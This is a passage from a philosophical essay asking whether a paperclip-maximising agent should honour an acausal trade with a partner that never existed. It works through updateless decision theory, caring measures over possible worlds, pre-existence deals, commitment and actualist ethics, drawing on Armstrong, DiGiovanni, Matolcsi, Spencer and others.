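| 8 and 8 | √16 = 4 | √8 ≈ 2.83 |

If both worlds are real, the agent doesn't mind whether it gets the even split, but if only one is real, it prefers the even split because that protects it against ending up with nothing.

Whether the other world is real can decide whether a trade is worthwhile. Suppose that A and B can each make 16 goods, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and that A's value is the square root of the total number of paperclips. If they don't trade, A makes 16 paperclips and B makes none. If each spends half its material on the other's good, there are 8 paperclips in each world. When both worlds are real, A gains nothing from this trade, because the total is still 16. But if a coin toss will make only one of them real, the trade raises A's expected value before the toss from 2 to about 2.83, so A has a reason to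 trade even though B may never exist.

Other goals have the opposite effect. Suppose A wants only for reality to contain at least 20 paperclips, and each agent can give up 6 of its own 16 goods to make 12 of the other's. If they trade, there are 10 paperclips in world A and 12 in world B. If both worlds are real, the total is 22 and A gets what it wants. If only one is real, there will be fewer than 20 whether they trade or not, so the trade is useless to A.

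Such preferences needn't be strange. Price compares leaving $1,000 to each of seven children with leaving $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. No child is worse off under the second plan, but many people would reject it as unfair. If only one child were going to live to inherit, the unfairness would disappear and the second plan would be better. Price argues that it isn't irrational for someone who believes in many real branches to care in the same way about how things are distributed among them.

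An agent that cares about the total or the distribution across worlds has to settle what is real before it can decide what to do. Dai's original formula allows for such agents because it scores a complete account of how all the worlds run. The readings are interchangeable only in the simpler version, which gives each world its own score.

The readings also differ over evidence. Kent points out that a number could be a guide to how much to care about each branch without being a guide to which observations confirm a theory. Physicists doubt a theory when they see something it made very unlikely. If "unlikely" only meant that they had cared little about that branch, it isn't clear why they should doubt the theory. Greaves argues that a caring measure can serve both purposes, because it fixes people's bets and their bets constrain how they should revise their beliefs, but concedes that this defence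 isn't conclusive. The question matters for A too, because A needs evidence from its own world to work out what B would have been like.

### Can an agent care about whatever it likes?

If the weights are values, nothing obvious prevents an agent from choosing strange ones. Dai was willing to accept this for a single agent, but it is more awkward for two agents who want to trade.

Suppose that each agent gives its own world a weight of 0.9 and the other's 0.1, perhaps because it is more attached to its home. Each can still make three of the other's good for every one of its own that it gives up. A benefits only if B gives up at least three staples for every paperclip that A gives up, and B benefits only if A gives up at least three paperclips for every staple that B gives up. No terms satisfy both conditions. When the agents shared a prior, they could always find acceptable terms, even if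 one of them had to give up much more than the other. If the weights were beliefs or amounts of reality fluid, an agent could suspect that it or the other agent had made a mistake, but if they are only values, there may be no mistake to correct.

When Garrabrant described the view, a reader objected that it made little sense to care less about people because they lived under uglier laws of physics. Dai suggested a way of favouring simple worlds while treating everyone equally. You write each world's program as an endless string of zeros and ones. You divide your care equally between strings that start with 0 and strings that start with 1, then divide each half equally by the second digit, and so on. A world that needs only its first 10 digits gets 1/1,024 of your care, because the remaining digits can be anything. A world that needs 20 gets about a millionth. In effect, there are more copies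 of the simpler world. Garrabrant liked the method but rejected the talk of copies, since counting copies in an infinite collection already requires a measure.

In 2009, one of Dai's readers asked why anyone should care about simple worlds if there was no fact about which world was real. A "wishful thinking" prior, under which everything works out as one would like, would be much more pleasant. With that prior, an agent that wanted paperclips could give all its weight to worlds already full of them and have no reason to trade.

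Dai replied that this wasn't the reader's actual prior, because people also care about worlds where things go badly and want to make those better. The reader asked what is special about simple worlds, since there are presumably infinitely many worlds where one wins without trying, and infinitely many where success depends on how much of one's skin is covered in red body paint. Dai asked whether the reader would put all their money into lottery tickets if it were proved that all possible worlds are real. If not, Dai argued, the reader already cared more about simple worlds.

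The reader called this a good point but still wondered what they would experience. They had tried wishful thinking when they were younger and had experienced failure. The reply is fair, since most people would say they avoid lottery tickets because they expect to lose. Dai's test shows that few people have wishful values, but not that someone who had them would be making a mistake.

The LessWrong post *PSA* (2026) objects more generally that probabilities, and especially existence itself, shouldn't depend entirely on what we prefer. Dai had answered a similar complaint by saying that thinking something doesn't make it so. Once a person's values are fixed, they can't choose which decisions are best and have to reason well to find them. That prevents people from believing whatever they like from one day to the next, but the starting point still depends on their values, which is what *PSA* objects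 to.

### Matolcsi's allocation of care

*Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), the first in a series of posts by David Matolcsi on these problems, considers a man who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. Matolcsi won't treat this belief as a matter of taste, like preferring chocolate to vanilla. But a formal prior doesn't settle the matter, because a world with Bigfoot next door has a very short program in some strange programming language.

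Matolcsi then tries to define a probability by the odds at which someone would bet. But a bet also depends on how much the prize is worth. Someone who wins a bet on hyperinflation collects money that no longer buys much. Matolcsi therefore imagines bets whose prize is a happy planet, far away and unaffected by anything on Earth. This works for rain or inflation, but not for a bet on how many alien civilisations there are, because another happy planet may add less value if there are already a great many. As in the square-root example, no bet can separate what someone believes from what they care about when value depends on everything that is real.

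Matolcsi also rejects reality fluid, arguing that nobody could find out how it was distributed, since a person who walked into a part of the room with less of it wouldn't notice anything. Even if it existed, people would still have to decide which worlds to care about.

In the last post, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi proposes "Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care". An agent divides its care among many ways of weighting worlds and moments, and the share each one gets limits the value it can contribute. One that gets 2% can never contribute more than 2% of the total, even if the agent learns there are a hundred times as many stars as it thought. This limit prevents a world from dominating every decision just because someone promises an infinite reward there.

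Unlike Garrabrant, Matolcsi gives only about 0.1% of this care to mathematically simple worlds as such. The rest goes to many other kinds, such as the most dramatic, the best and the worst. Matolcsi thinks it would be cheating to care only about simple worlds from the start, since simplicity appeals to us partly because we have already seen how orderly this world is. Under a strict rule that moments count for more when they are easier to describe, a civilisation could also make itself easier to describe, and so more important, by building the largest obelisk in the universe. Matolcsi would refuse to give it extra weight for that.

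Matolcsi argues that a person with such odd values would still behave fairly normally, because most of their influence is over simple worlds. Our world appears to follow simple laws, so a person in it can directly affect the 0.1% of their care that is for simple worlds. They can affect the rest only if acting in a simple-looking world helps a dramatic or beautiful one, perhaps because a god is testing people. Matolcsi gives such stories a weight of 0.1%, then divides by four because they are contrived. That leaves about 0.025% of the person's care, against 0.1% for simple worlds, so the odd weightings account for about a fifth of the person's influence. Matolcsi halves this because we seem to live at an unusually important time for simple worlds, then cuts it to 1% because it is so hard to know what would help the other worlds. Matolcsi concludes that the practical effect is small, such as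 perhaps calling one's grandparents a little more often.

Matolcsi admits that the numbers are more or less made up. The argument also relies on judging how plausible various stories are, which looks a lot like assigning probabilities. But it shows how evidence can matter to someone whose weights are values, because evidence changes what they can influence without changing what they care about.

That is close to what a defender of updateless trade needs. If B's policy would have matched A's, seeing the coin land doesn't reduce A's influence on world B. Matolcsi also thinks that possibilities separated by something as mundane as a coin toss should share one broad weighting, so A would care about world B as much after the toss as before. But someone who cares only about what is real could just as consistently not care about world B at all.

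### Adding up everything

*PSA* proposes doing without weights. The idea comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who has argued for evaluating infinite quantities with hyperreal numbers, in which infinity plus one is greater than infinity. If infinite totals can differ in size, perhaps an agent could add up everything it cares about across all possible realities and compare the results.

The total would depend on the order in which the agent added up the worlds. Suppose an act creates a paperclip in infinitely many worlds and destroys one in infinitely many others. If the agent alternates between gains and losses, its running total never gets above one. If it counts two gains for every loss, the total grows without limit. The author recognises this problem and suggests that the only principled order might come from listing worlds as computer programs. But that could bring back a preference for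 simple worlds, along with some of the difficulties the proposal was meant to avoid.

A commenter objected that counting can't replace probability even for a biased quantum coin, which produces two outcomes with unequal chances. The author answered that the proposal adds up whole universes, and that one could still use quantum mechanical weights within each universe. So the proposal removes only the weights between universes. It also counts every possible reality in full, which makes sense only if they are all real. An agent that believes in a single world would count only what happens there, so A's total would include no paperclips from B.

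## Is there any profit in a deal struck before one existed?

Even someone who believes there is only one world might think that A should make staples, because A would have agreed to the trade before the coin toss. This is a pre-existence deal, which agents are supposed to honour because they would have made it before knowing which of them would exist. In its widest form, the deal covers every possible set of values, weighted by a prior, and each agent must ignore the fact that it exists. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong argues that an existing agent has nothing to gain from such a deal. He compares it to insurance against never existing, which cannot benefit anyone who already exists.

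### Why an agent might change how it decides

Armstrong starts from a familiar criticism of causal decision theory. A causal agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem and can rewrite its own decision procedure will make itself take one box, because by its own causal reasoning the change will get it more money.

However, the agent will do this only for some predictions. If the predictor has not yet scanned the agent, the change can cause a favourable prediction. If the scan happened last week, nothing the agent does today can affect what is in the box, so it still takes both boxes. Armstrong finds this clumsy. He prefers functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of a computation that the predictor has also worked out, so it takes one box even if the prediction is old.

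Armstrong then imagines an agent that recognises these links but otherwise picks the best act given what it knows. If it had thought about counterfactual mugging in advance, it would have turned itself into an agent that pays, since that policy is profitable before the toss. But if it first hears of the game when Omega reports that the coin landed tails, changing would cost it $100 and gain it nothing. Armstrong allows that there may be other arguments for paying, perhaps from symmetry or from the nature of rationality, but the agent can't expect a profit.

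Most agents can avoid this situation by changing early, but an agent cannot change before it exists. Armstrong imagines Omega telling you that you had an even chance of being born with quite different values, which strike you as stupid. You already have your own values when you hear this. You would lose something by serving the other values and gain nothing in return, and this has been true since the first moment of your life.

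| Situation when the agent can first commit | Does an agent that considers only effects profit? | Does an agent that also recognises links profit? |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with the prediction still to come | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem, with an old prediction and a closed box | No | Yes |
| Mugging, before the prediction and the toss | Yes | Yes |
| Mugging, after the agent learns that the coin landed tails | No | No |
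| Pre-existence deal with a partner the agent knows never existed | No | No |

Being born too late does not by itself rule out a profit. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor acts before the agent is born. A causal agent can't influence that prediction, so it gets only $1,000, even if it can bind itself to any plan. But an evidential agent still gains by taking one box, because it hasn't seen what is inside. A's difficulty is that it knows B doesn't exist. If A came into being without knowing this, it could trade with B as it would with any partner whose existence is uncertain.

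### Armstrong's exceptions

Armstrong allows that a pre-existence deal can be profitable in a few cases, such as when someone simulated both agents before either existed and let them negotiate. A may then be unable to tell whether it is the simulation, as with an Omega that runs detailed simulations. Suppose that if the simulated A agrees, B will make 50 paperclips if it comes to exist. If B has even odds of existing, that is worth 25 paperclips on average. A real A would lose 10 by agreeing. A should then agree if it thinks the chance that it is simulated is more than about 29%.

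Armstrong previously argued that it should not matter whether Omega simulates an agent or predicts it in some other way. He rejects that argument here because the exception applies only to an agent that might be the simulation.

A deal can also be profitable if other agents enforce it. If a large network of agents honours pre-existence deals and punishes those who don't, A should give up the 10 paperclips whenever it expects to lose more than that by being punished. This is ordinary self-interest, since the agents who punish A exist. But it is hard to see how such a network would get started, because its first members would have had to honour these deals before anyone enforced them.

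Finally, the other possible worlds may be real, and A may care about what happens in them. Armstrong sees no philosophical difference between another real world and a part of our own world that no signal can reach. A would then be making an ordinary acausal trade, and its profit wouldn't depend on what it would have agreed to before it existed.

### Profit by whose reckoning?

An updateless agent can object that Armstrong counts only profit ex post. Ex ante, the trade brings 20 more paperclips on average. If those count as profit, A gives up profit by refusing.

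Each side has accused the other of assuming what it needs to prove. Meacham describes a rule under which agents do what they would have bound themselves to do at the start. Some people ask why it is reasonable to act on initial beliefs instead of current ones, and Meacham answers that the question is circular if "reasonable" just means best by one's current beliefs. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, makes the opposite complaint about a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. DiGiovanni argues that a policy of taking one box maximises money according to someone who hasn't seen the contents, but that calling it the best policy for someone who has seen them assumes that they should be updateless.

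Asking which agents do better doesn't settle the matter either. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, argues that the two sides disagree about what doing better means when an agent is uncertain. The updateless agent does better on average over both results of the toss, but the updating agent does better, by 100 to 90, if we count only the paperclips in the world that came about.

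But part of Armstrong's argument doesn't depend on the meaning of "profit". Causal decision theory is criticised because an agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem would, by its own standard, want to abandon the theory. This criticism doesn't apply to refusing pre-existence deals, because an updating agent that refuses them never has a reason, by its own standard, to change. Armstrong adds that even if some abstract principle required ideal agents to honour these deals, humans are not ideal agents and don't have to, and neither do the agents they create. He had taken a similarly practical view in *Anthropic decision theory*, where he recommended his own theory for the gains it makes possible rather than as the ideal one.

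This doesn't show that an updating agent is right, only that it has no reason of its own to change. Defenders of updateless reasoning reply that updating can lead an agent into a certain loss. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) discusses a well-known example involving Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday, scientists toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't tell one waking from another. Choosing convenient numbers, suppose they offer her these bets:

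| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Offered on Sunday | +$17 | −$14 |
| Offered at each waking | −$19 | +$6 each time |
| Total if she accepts every bet | −$2 | −$2 |

On Sunday, the first bet is worth $1.50 on average. When she wakes, Beauty may reason that tails is twice as likely as heads, because it produces twice as many wakings. If she is an evidential agent, she also expects to make the same choice at both wakings, so she counts the $6 twice. The second bet then seems worth about $1.67. She accepts both bets and loses $2 however the coin landed. If she had chosen a policy on Sunday, she would have taken only the first bet.

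DiGiovanni agrees that Beauty should bind herself on Sunday if she can. If she can't, she is no longer choosing between pairs of bets when she wakes, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to decide as if it were still Sunday. For the same reason, DiGiovanni thinks someone who can commit in advance should pay Omega, and someone who is "born into" the problem should not. DiGiovanni admits having no proof against people who hold as a basic principle that choices should be best by the prior.

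The example supports planning ahead better than it supports deals struck before one existed. Beauty existed on Sunday, and she ends up poorer by her own count. But if A refuses to trade, it ends up with 100 paperclips instead of 90. Nobody in A's world can identify a certain loss of paperclips, because the 20 missing ones appear only in an average that includes a world that never came about.

### Should an agent stick to its plans?

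Economists and philosophers were already arguing in the 1980s about whether outcomes that can no longer happen should influence a choice. In that debate, "consequentialism" meant the view that they should not. The economist Mark Machina rejected it in 1989. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. The daughter wins, but the son asks for another toss, pointing out that his mother still prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child. She refuses because he has had his chance. A year later, the philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent carries out the plan it judged best at the start even if it would choose differently when starting afresh.

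The mother is a poor model for A, though. She cares about fairness between two real children, so the earlier toss affects how good it is to give the daughter the treat now. A wants only paperclips, and the toss doesn't change how much it wants them.

*The possibility of speculative trade between dynamically consistent agents* (Halevy, 2004) defines dynamic consistency by comparing plans that differ only in what happens in the event that actually occurs. Ordinary expected-utility agents meet this condition while ignoring forgone outcomes, because they value what happens in each event separately. Yet such an agent refuses to pay Omega after seeing tails. The condition doesn't apply to its plans for tails, because those plans also affect what Omega does on heads. Machina's argument that forgone outcomes can matter therefore doesn't establish that A should pay to influence one.

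Resolute agents can even end up with a plan they never wanted. In an example adapted from Halevy, with fruit in place of abstract outcomes, Alice has a contract that gives her a banana whatever the weather. She would rather have an apple in one kind of weather and a banana in the other, but an apple in both is her least favourite. When it rains, she considers an apple now together with the banana she would have had in dry weather. She likes that combination, so she swaps. She would have swapped in dry weather for the same reason, so she gets an apple whatever the weather. Bob, who doesn't know the weather and likes the new contract best, agrees to the swap. To avoid this, an agent has to choose its policy as a whole, as updateless agents do, rather than just remember what it has forgone.

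Other philosophers blame agents' inability to bind themselves. Meacham discusses an example from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. No single piece affects whether she is expelled, so she accepts every one and ends up 9 worse off than if she had refused them all. If Eve could bind herself, she would accept some large finite number. The three philosophers concluded that the ability to bind oneself is valuable and that ordinary decision theory is not at fault.

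Meacham disagrees, because an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem. The original Eve still needs a way to choose. Under Meacham's alternative, "committal" decision theory, an agent follows the strategy s with the highest value of

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w, s) × iu(w)

Here ic(w, s) is the probability of world w if the agent follows s, according to its initial beliefs, and iu(w) is how good that world is by the agent's initial values. The sum covers all possible worlds. The agent does what it would have bound itself to do, even if it never made a promise or plan.

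This is close to Dai's formula, but Meacham leaves open what counts as an initial belief. It could be the first belief the agent actually had, or the belief that someone with no evidence should have. If A knew from the start that B didn't exist, then under the first definition it keeps its material. Under the second, it still gives weight to B's world, and makes staples if its policy is linked to B's.

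Meacham supports the theory by appealing to cases where its advice seems right. Eve can avoid disaster by following the beliefs she had before Satan's first offer, so her case doesn't support following beliefs from before she existed. *How to not do decision theory backwards* rejects appeals to such cases altogether. In DiGiovanni's view, a strong feeling that an agent should pay can help us look for a reason, but isn't itself a reason.

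### Intentions are not commitments

DiGiovanni doubts that even real plans bind anyone. DiGiovanni builds on Hedden, who holds in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, for judging rationality, a person's relation to their later self is not importantly different from their relation to another person. On this view, an earlier self can bind a later one, for example by signing a contract with penalties. But merely intending that the later self pay doesn't oblige it to, just as announcing support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

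DiGiovanni applies this to Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a driver who is good at reading people will rescue someone stranded in the desert only if that person will pay on reaching the city. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that the hitchhiker would gladly rig a bomb to blow off their own arm if they failed to pay, and asked why they don't skip the bomb and just pay. In reply, DiGiovanni asks you to imagine that you are the hitchhiker and that your mother, who wants you to live as much as you do, meets you in the city. The driver, who is harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it, because you are already safe, and DiGiovanni thinks the same is true of your later self.

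In a 2026 discussion on *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, a participant summarised an argument by Elga against treating plans as binding: if someone cares only about money and breaking a plan costs them nothing, a rule against breaking plans has no more basis than a rule against breaking mirrors. DiGiovanni replied that a binding commitment differs from a plan because it leaves no later choice. The participant also held that only the consequences from now on matter. Someone else pointed out that a hitchhiker who thought this way would be left in the desert. The participant agreed that this was a problem for the hitchhiker but did not think it counted against the principle.

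*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats updateless choices as something like cooperation with one's past self. That account may appeal to a hitchhiker who remembers being in the desert, but A has no past self from before the toss, so it would have to cooperate with a hypothetical one.

### Who could bind an agent from its first moment?

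A designer can commit a machine to a trade before switching it on. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether a factory builds a paperclip machine or a staple machine, and the designer wants only paperclips. Before the toss, the designer gains by programming both machines to make the trade, because it yields 20 more paperclips on average. If the toss has already favoured the paperclip machine, programming it to trade would just leave the designer with 10 fewer paperclips. A designer who valued both goods equally would program either machine to make both, before or after the toss, because that yields 140 goods instead of 100.

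So an agent can be a party to a deal made before it existed. But the deal was profitable for the agent's designer, who existed at the time and had not yet seen the result. The designer's own values also came from somewhere, and if we go back far enough we reach an agent that nobody designed and that had no one to commit it in advance.

If only one world is real, A has no reason to trade, even if it could commit in its first instant, before it had worked out what it was. A machine might start running before it reads the file containing its goal, which is equally likely to be paperclips or staples. Either way, the trade would leave it with 90 of the good it wants instead of 100. To profit, the machine would have to know that it wanted paperclips without knowing which world it was in. A can't be in that position, since its wanting paperclips shows how the coin landed. A simulated A can be in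 that position, and so can a designer who wants paperclips before the toss.

Dai raised a different worry in the comments under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. An agent that expects its future self to act against its present wishes has reason to make that self updateless. So over time, most agents will be updateless, either because they changed themselves or because someone created them that way. Dai found it strange that updating could be correct if hardly anyone did it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because a predecessor bound them, and that an agent with no such predecessor is in a different situation.

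Dai then asked which prior an agent should adopt. Suppose you resolve today that if updateless reasoning ever convinces you, you will follow the prior you have now. Later, once convinced, you might reflect that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had known about the idea. You could then treat the fact that you didn't as a historical accident and follow the prior you had at fifteen. The same reasoning could take you back to a prior from before you were born. DiGiovanni answered that failing to follow an older prior would be a mistake only from the point of view of a hypothetical predecessor. Another commenter asked whether you would want your ten-year-old self to be able to fix your decisions forever.

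DiGiovanni's stopping point is less arbitrary than it may look, because an agent makes itself updateless for the benefits it expects at that time. It will then pay in muggings whose coins it has not yet seen, but it has no reason to pay in those it already knows it has lost. If A fixes its beliefs today, those beliefs already rule out B's world.

### Could an updateless agent want to stop?

An agent that is already updateless, with a prior that includes B's world, would use that prior to decide whether to become an updating agent. By that prior, the change would mean fewer paperclips on average, so the agent stays updateless even after learning that B never existed. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies this kind of stability for several versions of updateless decision theory, asking which properties agents keep when they can modify themselves. But stability alone can't show that the prior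 was a good one to keep.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, thinks that keeping such a deal can leave an agent worse off. An updateless agent can still use information, for example by pressing a red button when it sees a red light and a blue button when it sees a blue one. But its prior determines in advance which observations its actions will depend on, and the agent may have fixed that prior when it knew very little.

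Soto illustrates the danger with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Suppose a driver gains 3 if only the other swerves, loses 1 if only they swerve, and loses 20 in a crash. The driver believes opponents will always go straight against someone who swerves, but nine in ten will swerve for someone who never does. Swerving is then worth −1 and never swerving is worth 0.7 on average, so the driver commits to going straight. If both drivers reason like this, they crash. Each also has an incentive to commit before learning or even thinking much about the other, because doing so might show that swerving was the better response.

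One commenter replied that information should never harm a properly designed updateless agent, because at worst the agent could ignore it and act as it would have otherwise. Soto agreed that such an agent need not avoid information, but said it could still be wrong in advance about which information to act on. The commenter also suggested going straight often enough to make a bully regret its commitment, so that others would find it better to cooperate. Soto thought such methods might work well among the agents we are likely to meet. But only complete updatelessness would guarantee that an agent never wished it had committed earlier, and Soto considers that too risky because the agent could never correct a bad starting point.

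There are many positions between updating on everything and updating on nothing. One is open-minded updatelessness, which allows an agent to revise its policy when it thinks of possibilities it had not considered. But agents that stop updating at different points may disagree on the terms of a deal, or on whether there is one. Soto gave a less than 50% chance that most superintelligent AI systems would settle on the same, high degree of updatelessness and be able to trade from behind roughly the same veil of ignorance.

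## Can benefits to those who never exist give anyone a reason?

Armstrong objected that A gains nothing from a deal with a partner who never existed. Another objection is that the partner gains nothing either. If the coin toss brought A into existence, B has no interests for A to serve, and the 50 staples that A makes benefit nobody.

The agent who exists ends up 10 worse off however the coin lands, so the loss isn't just bad luck. Before the toss, the trade raises the expected amount of each agent's favourite good, but the 50 goods that one agent makes for the other always appear in the world where the other doesn't exist, so nobody there wants them.

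So anyone who thinks an outcome can be good only if it is good for somebody who exists will see a loss whichever way the coin lands. Philosophers call this kind of view about whose interests count actualism. They also use the word for a claim about what exists, and a person can accept either claim without the other.

### Is there any such thing as a merely possible agent?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Possibilism-Actualism Debate* uses the example of the Pope to introduce the question of whether merely possible people exist. Robert Prevost has no children, but he might have had some if he had become a mathematics professor and married a colleague. It is hard to say what makes this true, because if nobody could have had different parents, no existing person could have been his child. Possibilists answer that reality also contains merely possible people, who aren't actual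 but could have been. Actualists deny this because they think that to exist is to be actual. Most philosophers are actualists, but they then need another account of the Pope's possible children.

Even if possibilists are right that there is such a thing as B, B doesn't want staples. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a merely possible bald man is neither bald nor a man, only something that could have been both. By the same reasoning, a merely possible staple agent is only something that could have wanted staples.

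Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, raise a related problem for the philosopher Ingmar Persson's view that never existing is worse for a merely possible being than having a good life. They argue that one thing can be better for a being than another only if both have some value for it. The number seven isn't colder than water, because it has no temperature. Never existing may likewise have no value for B, not even a neutral one. Bykvist and Campbell also see no reason to think that things can go well or badly for something with no mind, body or location.

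Under Lewis's modal realism, B would have real wants, because even merely possible donkeys are as concrete as ours (Bricker 2014). But then A is trading with a real partner. If modal realism is false, B receives nothing.

### When a choice decides who will exist

The ethical claim is that only the interests of actual people count. The philosopher W. V. Quine held this view, and included future people as long as they will exist. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Need for Merely Possible People*, connects it to Quine's refusal to believe in possibilities that aren't actual. But the ethical claim doesn't follow from that refusal. Bykvist and Campbell don't want to let merely possible beings "into the moral club", yet they think we can have a reason to create someone because that person would have a good life. For this to be a reason, it is enough that the person would have a good life if we created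 them.

Ethical actualism becomes complicated when a choice affects who will actually exist. Caspar Hare distinguished two forms of the view in *Voices from Another World* (2007). Under strong actualism, you judge every option by how it affects the people who actually exist, given what you in fact do. Under weak actualism, you judge each option by how it affects the people who would exist if you chose it.

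Jack Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, tests these views on a choice between creating nobody and creating Misery, who would have a miserable life. The choice affects nobody else. Spencer assumes that not existing is better for a person than a miserable life, which some philosophers dispute. If you create Misery, she is actual and would have been better off not existing, so strong actualism implies that you acted wrongly. If you don't create her, creating her would have harmed no actual person, so strong actualism implies that you were permitted to create her, though you would have lost that permission by acting on it.

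Spencer thinks a permission can't work like that, and proposes stable actualism. If some options are best both for the people who actually exist and for those who would exist if you chose that option, then those options are the permissible ones. The three views give these verdicts on Misery and on Joy, who would have a happy life:

| Choice, and what you in fact do | Strong actualism permits | Weak actualism permits | Stable actualism permits |
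|---|---|---|---|
| Misery or nobody: you create Misery | Only creating nobody | Only creating nobody | Only creating nobody |
| Misery or nobody: you create nobody | Either | Only creating nobody | Only creating nobody |
| Joy or nobody: you create Joy | Only creating Joy | Either | Only creating Joy |
| Joy or nobody: you create nobody | Either | Either | Either |

Strong actualism has a worse problem if you must create either Misery or someone even more miserable. Whichever person you create, it says that you should have created the other. Daniel Cohen defends the view by adding a rule for people who don't know which world will be actual. According to *The Parent Trap* (Campbell and Kaczmarek 2025), the rule treats wrongness as a matter of degree and tells you to choose the option with the least expected wrongness, so you should create Misery. Campbell and Kaczmarek are still troubled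 that you would know in advance that your act was objectively wrong.

They also raise an objection to all three views. Wilma can remain childless, with a well-being of 10. She can have a miserable child, which would raise her own well-being to 12 and give the child −1. Or she can first take a cure that would leave her with 2 and give the child 10. Strong actualism says she acts wrongly if she stays childless, because she is then the only actual person involved and would have been better off with the miserable child. She also acts wrongly if she has the miserable child, because the total is 11 and the cure would have made it 12. She can avoid acting wrongly only by taking the cure and having a child, even though this leaves her 8 worse off than staying childless. Weak actualism and both of Spencer's suggestions for completing stable actualism lead to the same result. Most people who think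 we have no duty to create happy children would find that hard to accept.

Gustafsson shows that ignoring merely possible people can even harm actual people. Suppose Alice exists whatever you do. If you stop at your first choice, she gets 3. If you continue, Bob will exist too, and you must choose between giving Alice 2 and Bob 5, or giving Alice 4 and Bob 1. Bob's interests would then count, so a utilitarian who considers only actual people would choose the first option, which has the higher total. You foresee that this would leave Alice with 2, so you stop, and she gets 3. But she could have had 4, and hers were the only interests that counted when you stopped.

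Gustafsson's case resembles a complaint that updateless agents make about updating agents. In both, someone changes the standard for judging choices partway through and does worse by the original standard. But Alice exists and is harmed, whereas nobody who exists is worse off if A refuses to trade.

### What these views imply for A

These problems for actualism don't help B, because they come from choices that affect who exists, and A's choice doesn't. The coin has already settled that A exists and B doesn't. Strong, weak and stable actualism therefore all imply that A should keep its 100 paperclips, because on each view only the interests of existing agents count.

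Cohen's rule has the same result even before the toss. Whichever agent exists would lose 10 units of the good it wants if it traded, so not knowing which agent that will be doesn't justify trading. The result would be different for a designer who existed before the toss and wanted paperclips, because that designer's interests would count however the coin landed.

B's interests could start to count if A were able to build B. Suppose that by building B, A would lose 10 paperclips and give B a good life with 50 staples, and that B's gain would outweigh A's loss. On all three views, A may build B, since B would then exist and have benefited. A may also leave B unbuilt, since nobody would then exist who had lost anything, so A can never wrong B by not building it.

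Rejecting actualism doesn't give A a reason to trade either. Richard Yetter Chappell, who responds to Spencer in *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret* (2021), thinks we have reason to create good lives, though he would give some priority to people who exist anyway. This view is more generous to possible people than Quine's, but it concerns people we could bring into existence. When A makes staples, it doesn't bring B into existence or give B a better life.

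Hare concludes that it can matter how somebody else would have fared in your place, even if they never come to exist. But this also counts against the trade. B is the agent who would have been in A's position if the coin had landed the other way, and the trade would have left B with 90 staples instead of 100.

### What "only the actual matters" could mean

The argument so far has assumed that A should act for the good of individuals, but A wants paperclips and is not trading for B's sake. The objection that only what is actual matters could mean three different things, and not all of them give A a reason to refuse the trade.

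The objection may be that only actual individuals have claims on us. That doesn't undermine the trade, because A can agree that it owes B nothing and that B gets nothing from the staples. A makes them because B would have made paperclips only if A's policy was to make staples. The claim does rule out making staples as a kindness to B, but that wouldn't be a trade.

They could instead mean that only actual outcomes have value. In that case, once A knows how the coin landed, the 50 paperclips that B would have made are worth nothing, while the 10 that A gives up are worth something. This blocks the trade for anyone who wants their sacrifices to do some good. It doesn't block a trade with a partner who may exist, because the paperclips may then be actual. It also doesn't block the trade for an agent that simply wants there to be paperclips in worlds that aren't actual. Decision theory usually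 takes an agent's preferences as given, and this agent gets what it wants even if those paperclips are worth nothing.

Finally, they could mean that the agent itself cares only about the actual world. If A does, it has no reason to trade with a B it knows never existed, however closely their policies match. But this may be true of only some agents.

At least one commenter on the forum post *Caring about possible people in far Worlds* reported caring only about real things, and counted something as real only if a chain of causes connected it to them. A distant region of our universe could pass that test even if it can't send us a signal, since it may share a past with us, but another possible world could not. The commenter could therefore care about what a distant partner does, but not about what a partner in another possible world would have done.

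The philosopher Robert Adams asked what would be wrong with bringing about evils if modal realism were true and every possible world were real, since those evils would happen in some other world anyway. Cresswell (2005) discusses Lewis's response to a self-interested version of this question, which asks why you should pursue what you want if a counterpart will get it when you don't. Lewis answered that we care about ourselves. So even someone who believes that other worlds are real needn't care equally about what happens in all of them.

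It is hard to say what a preference about the actual world is, though. Demski defended caring about other worlds on the grounds that the actual world contains facts about what would have happened in them. If it is an actual fact that B would have made 50 paperclips, then A could want that to be a fact while caring only about the actual world. To rule this out, the objector has to say that A cares about paperclips that exist, and not about facts about paperclips that would have existed. Many people's preferences are probably like that, but if A's aren't, the objector needs an argument that they should be, beyond repeating that B isn't actual.

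### Preferences without a bearer

Spencer gives a good reason to think A can have preferences about world B even though A doesn't exist there. An actual person can prefer a world in which they never existed. They would have no preferences in that world, but the preference they have in this one can still rank the two. In the same way, as long as A exists in the world where it makes the choice, it can prefer a world with 50 paperclips and no A to a world with no paperclips and no A.

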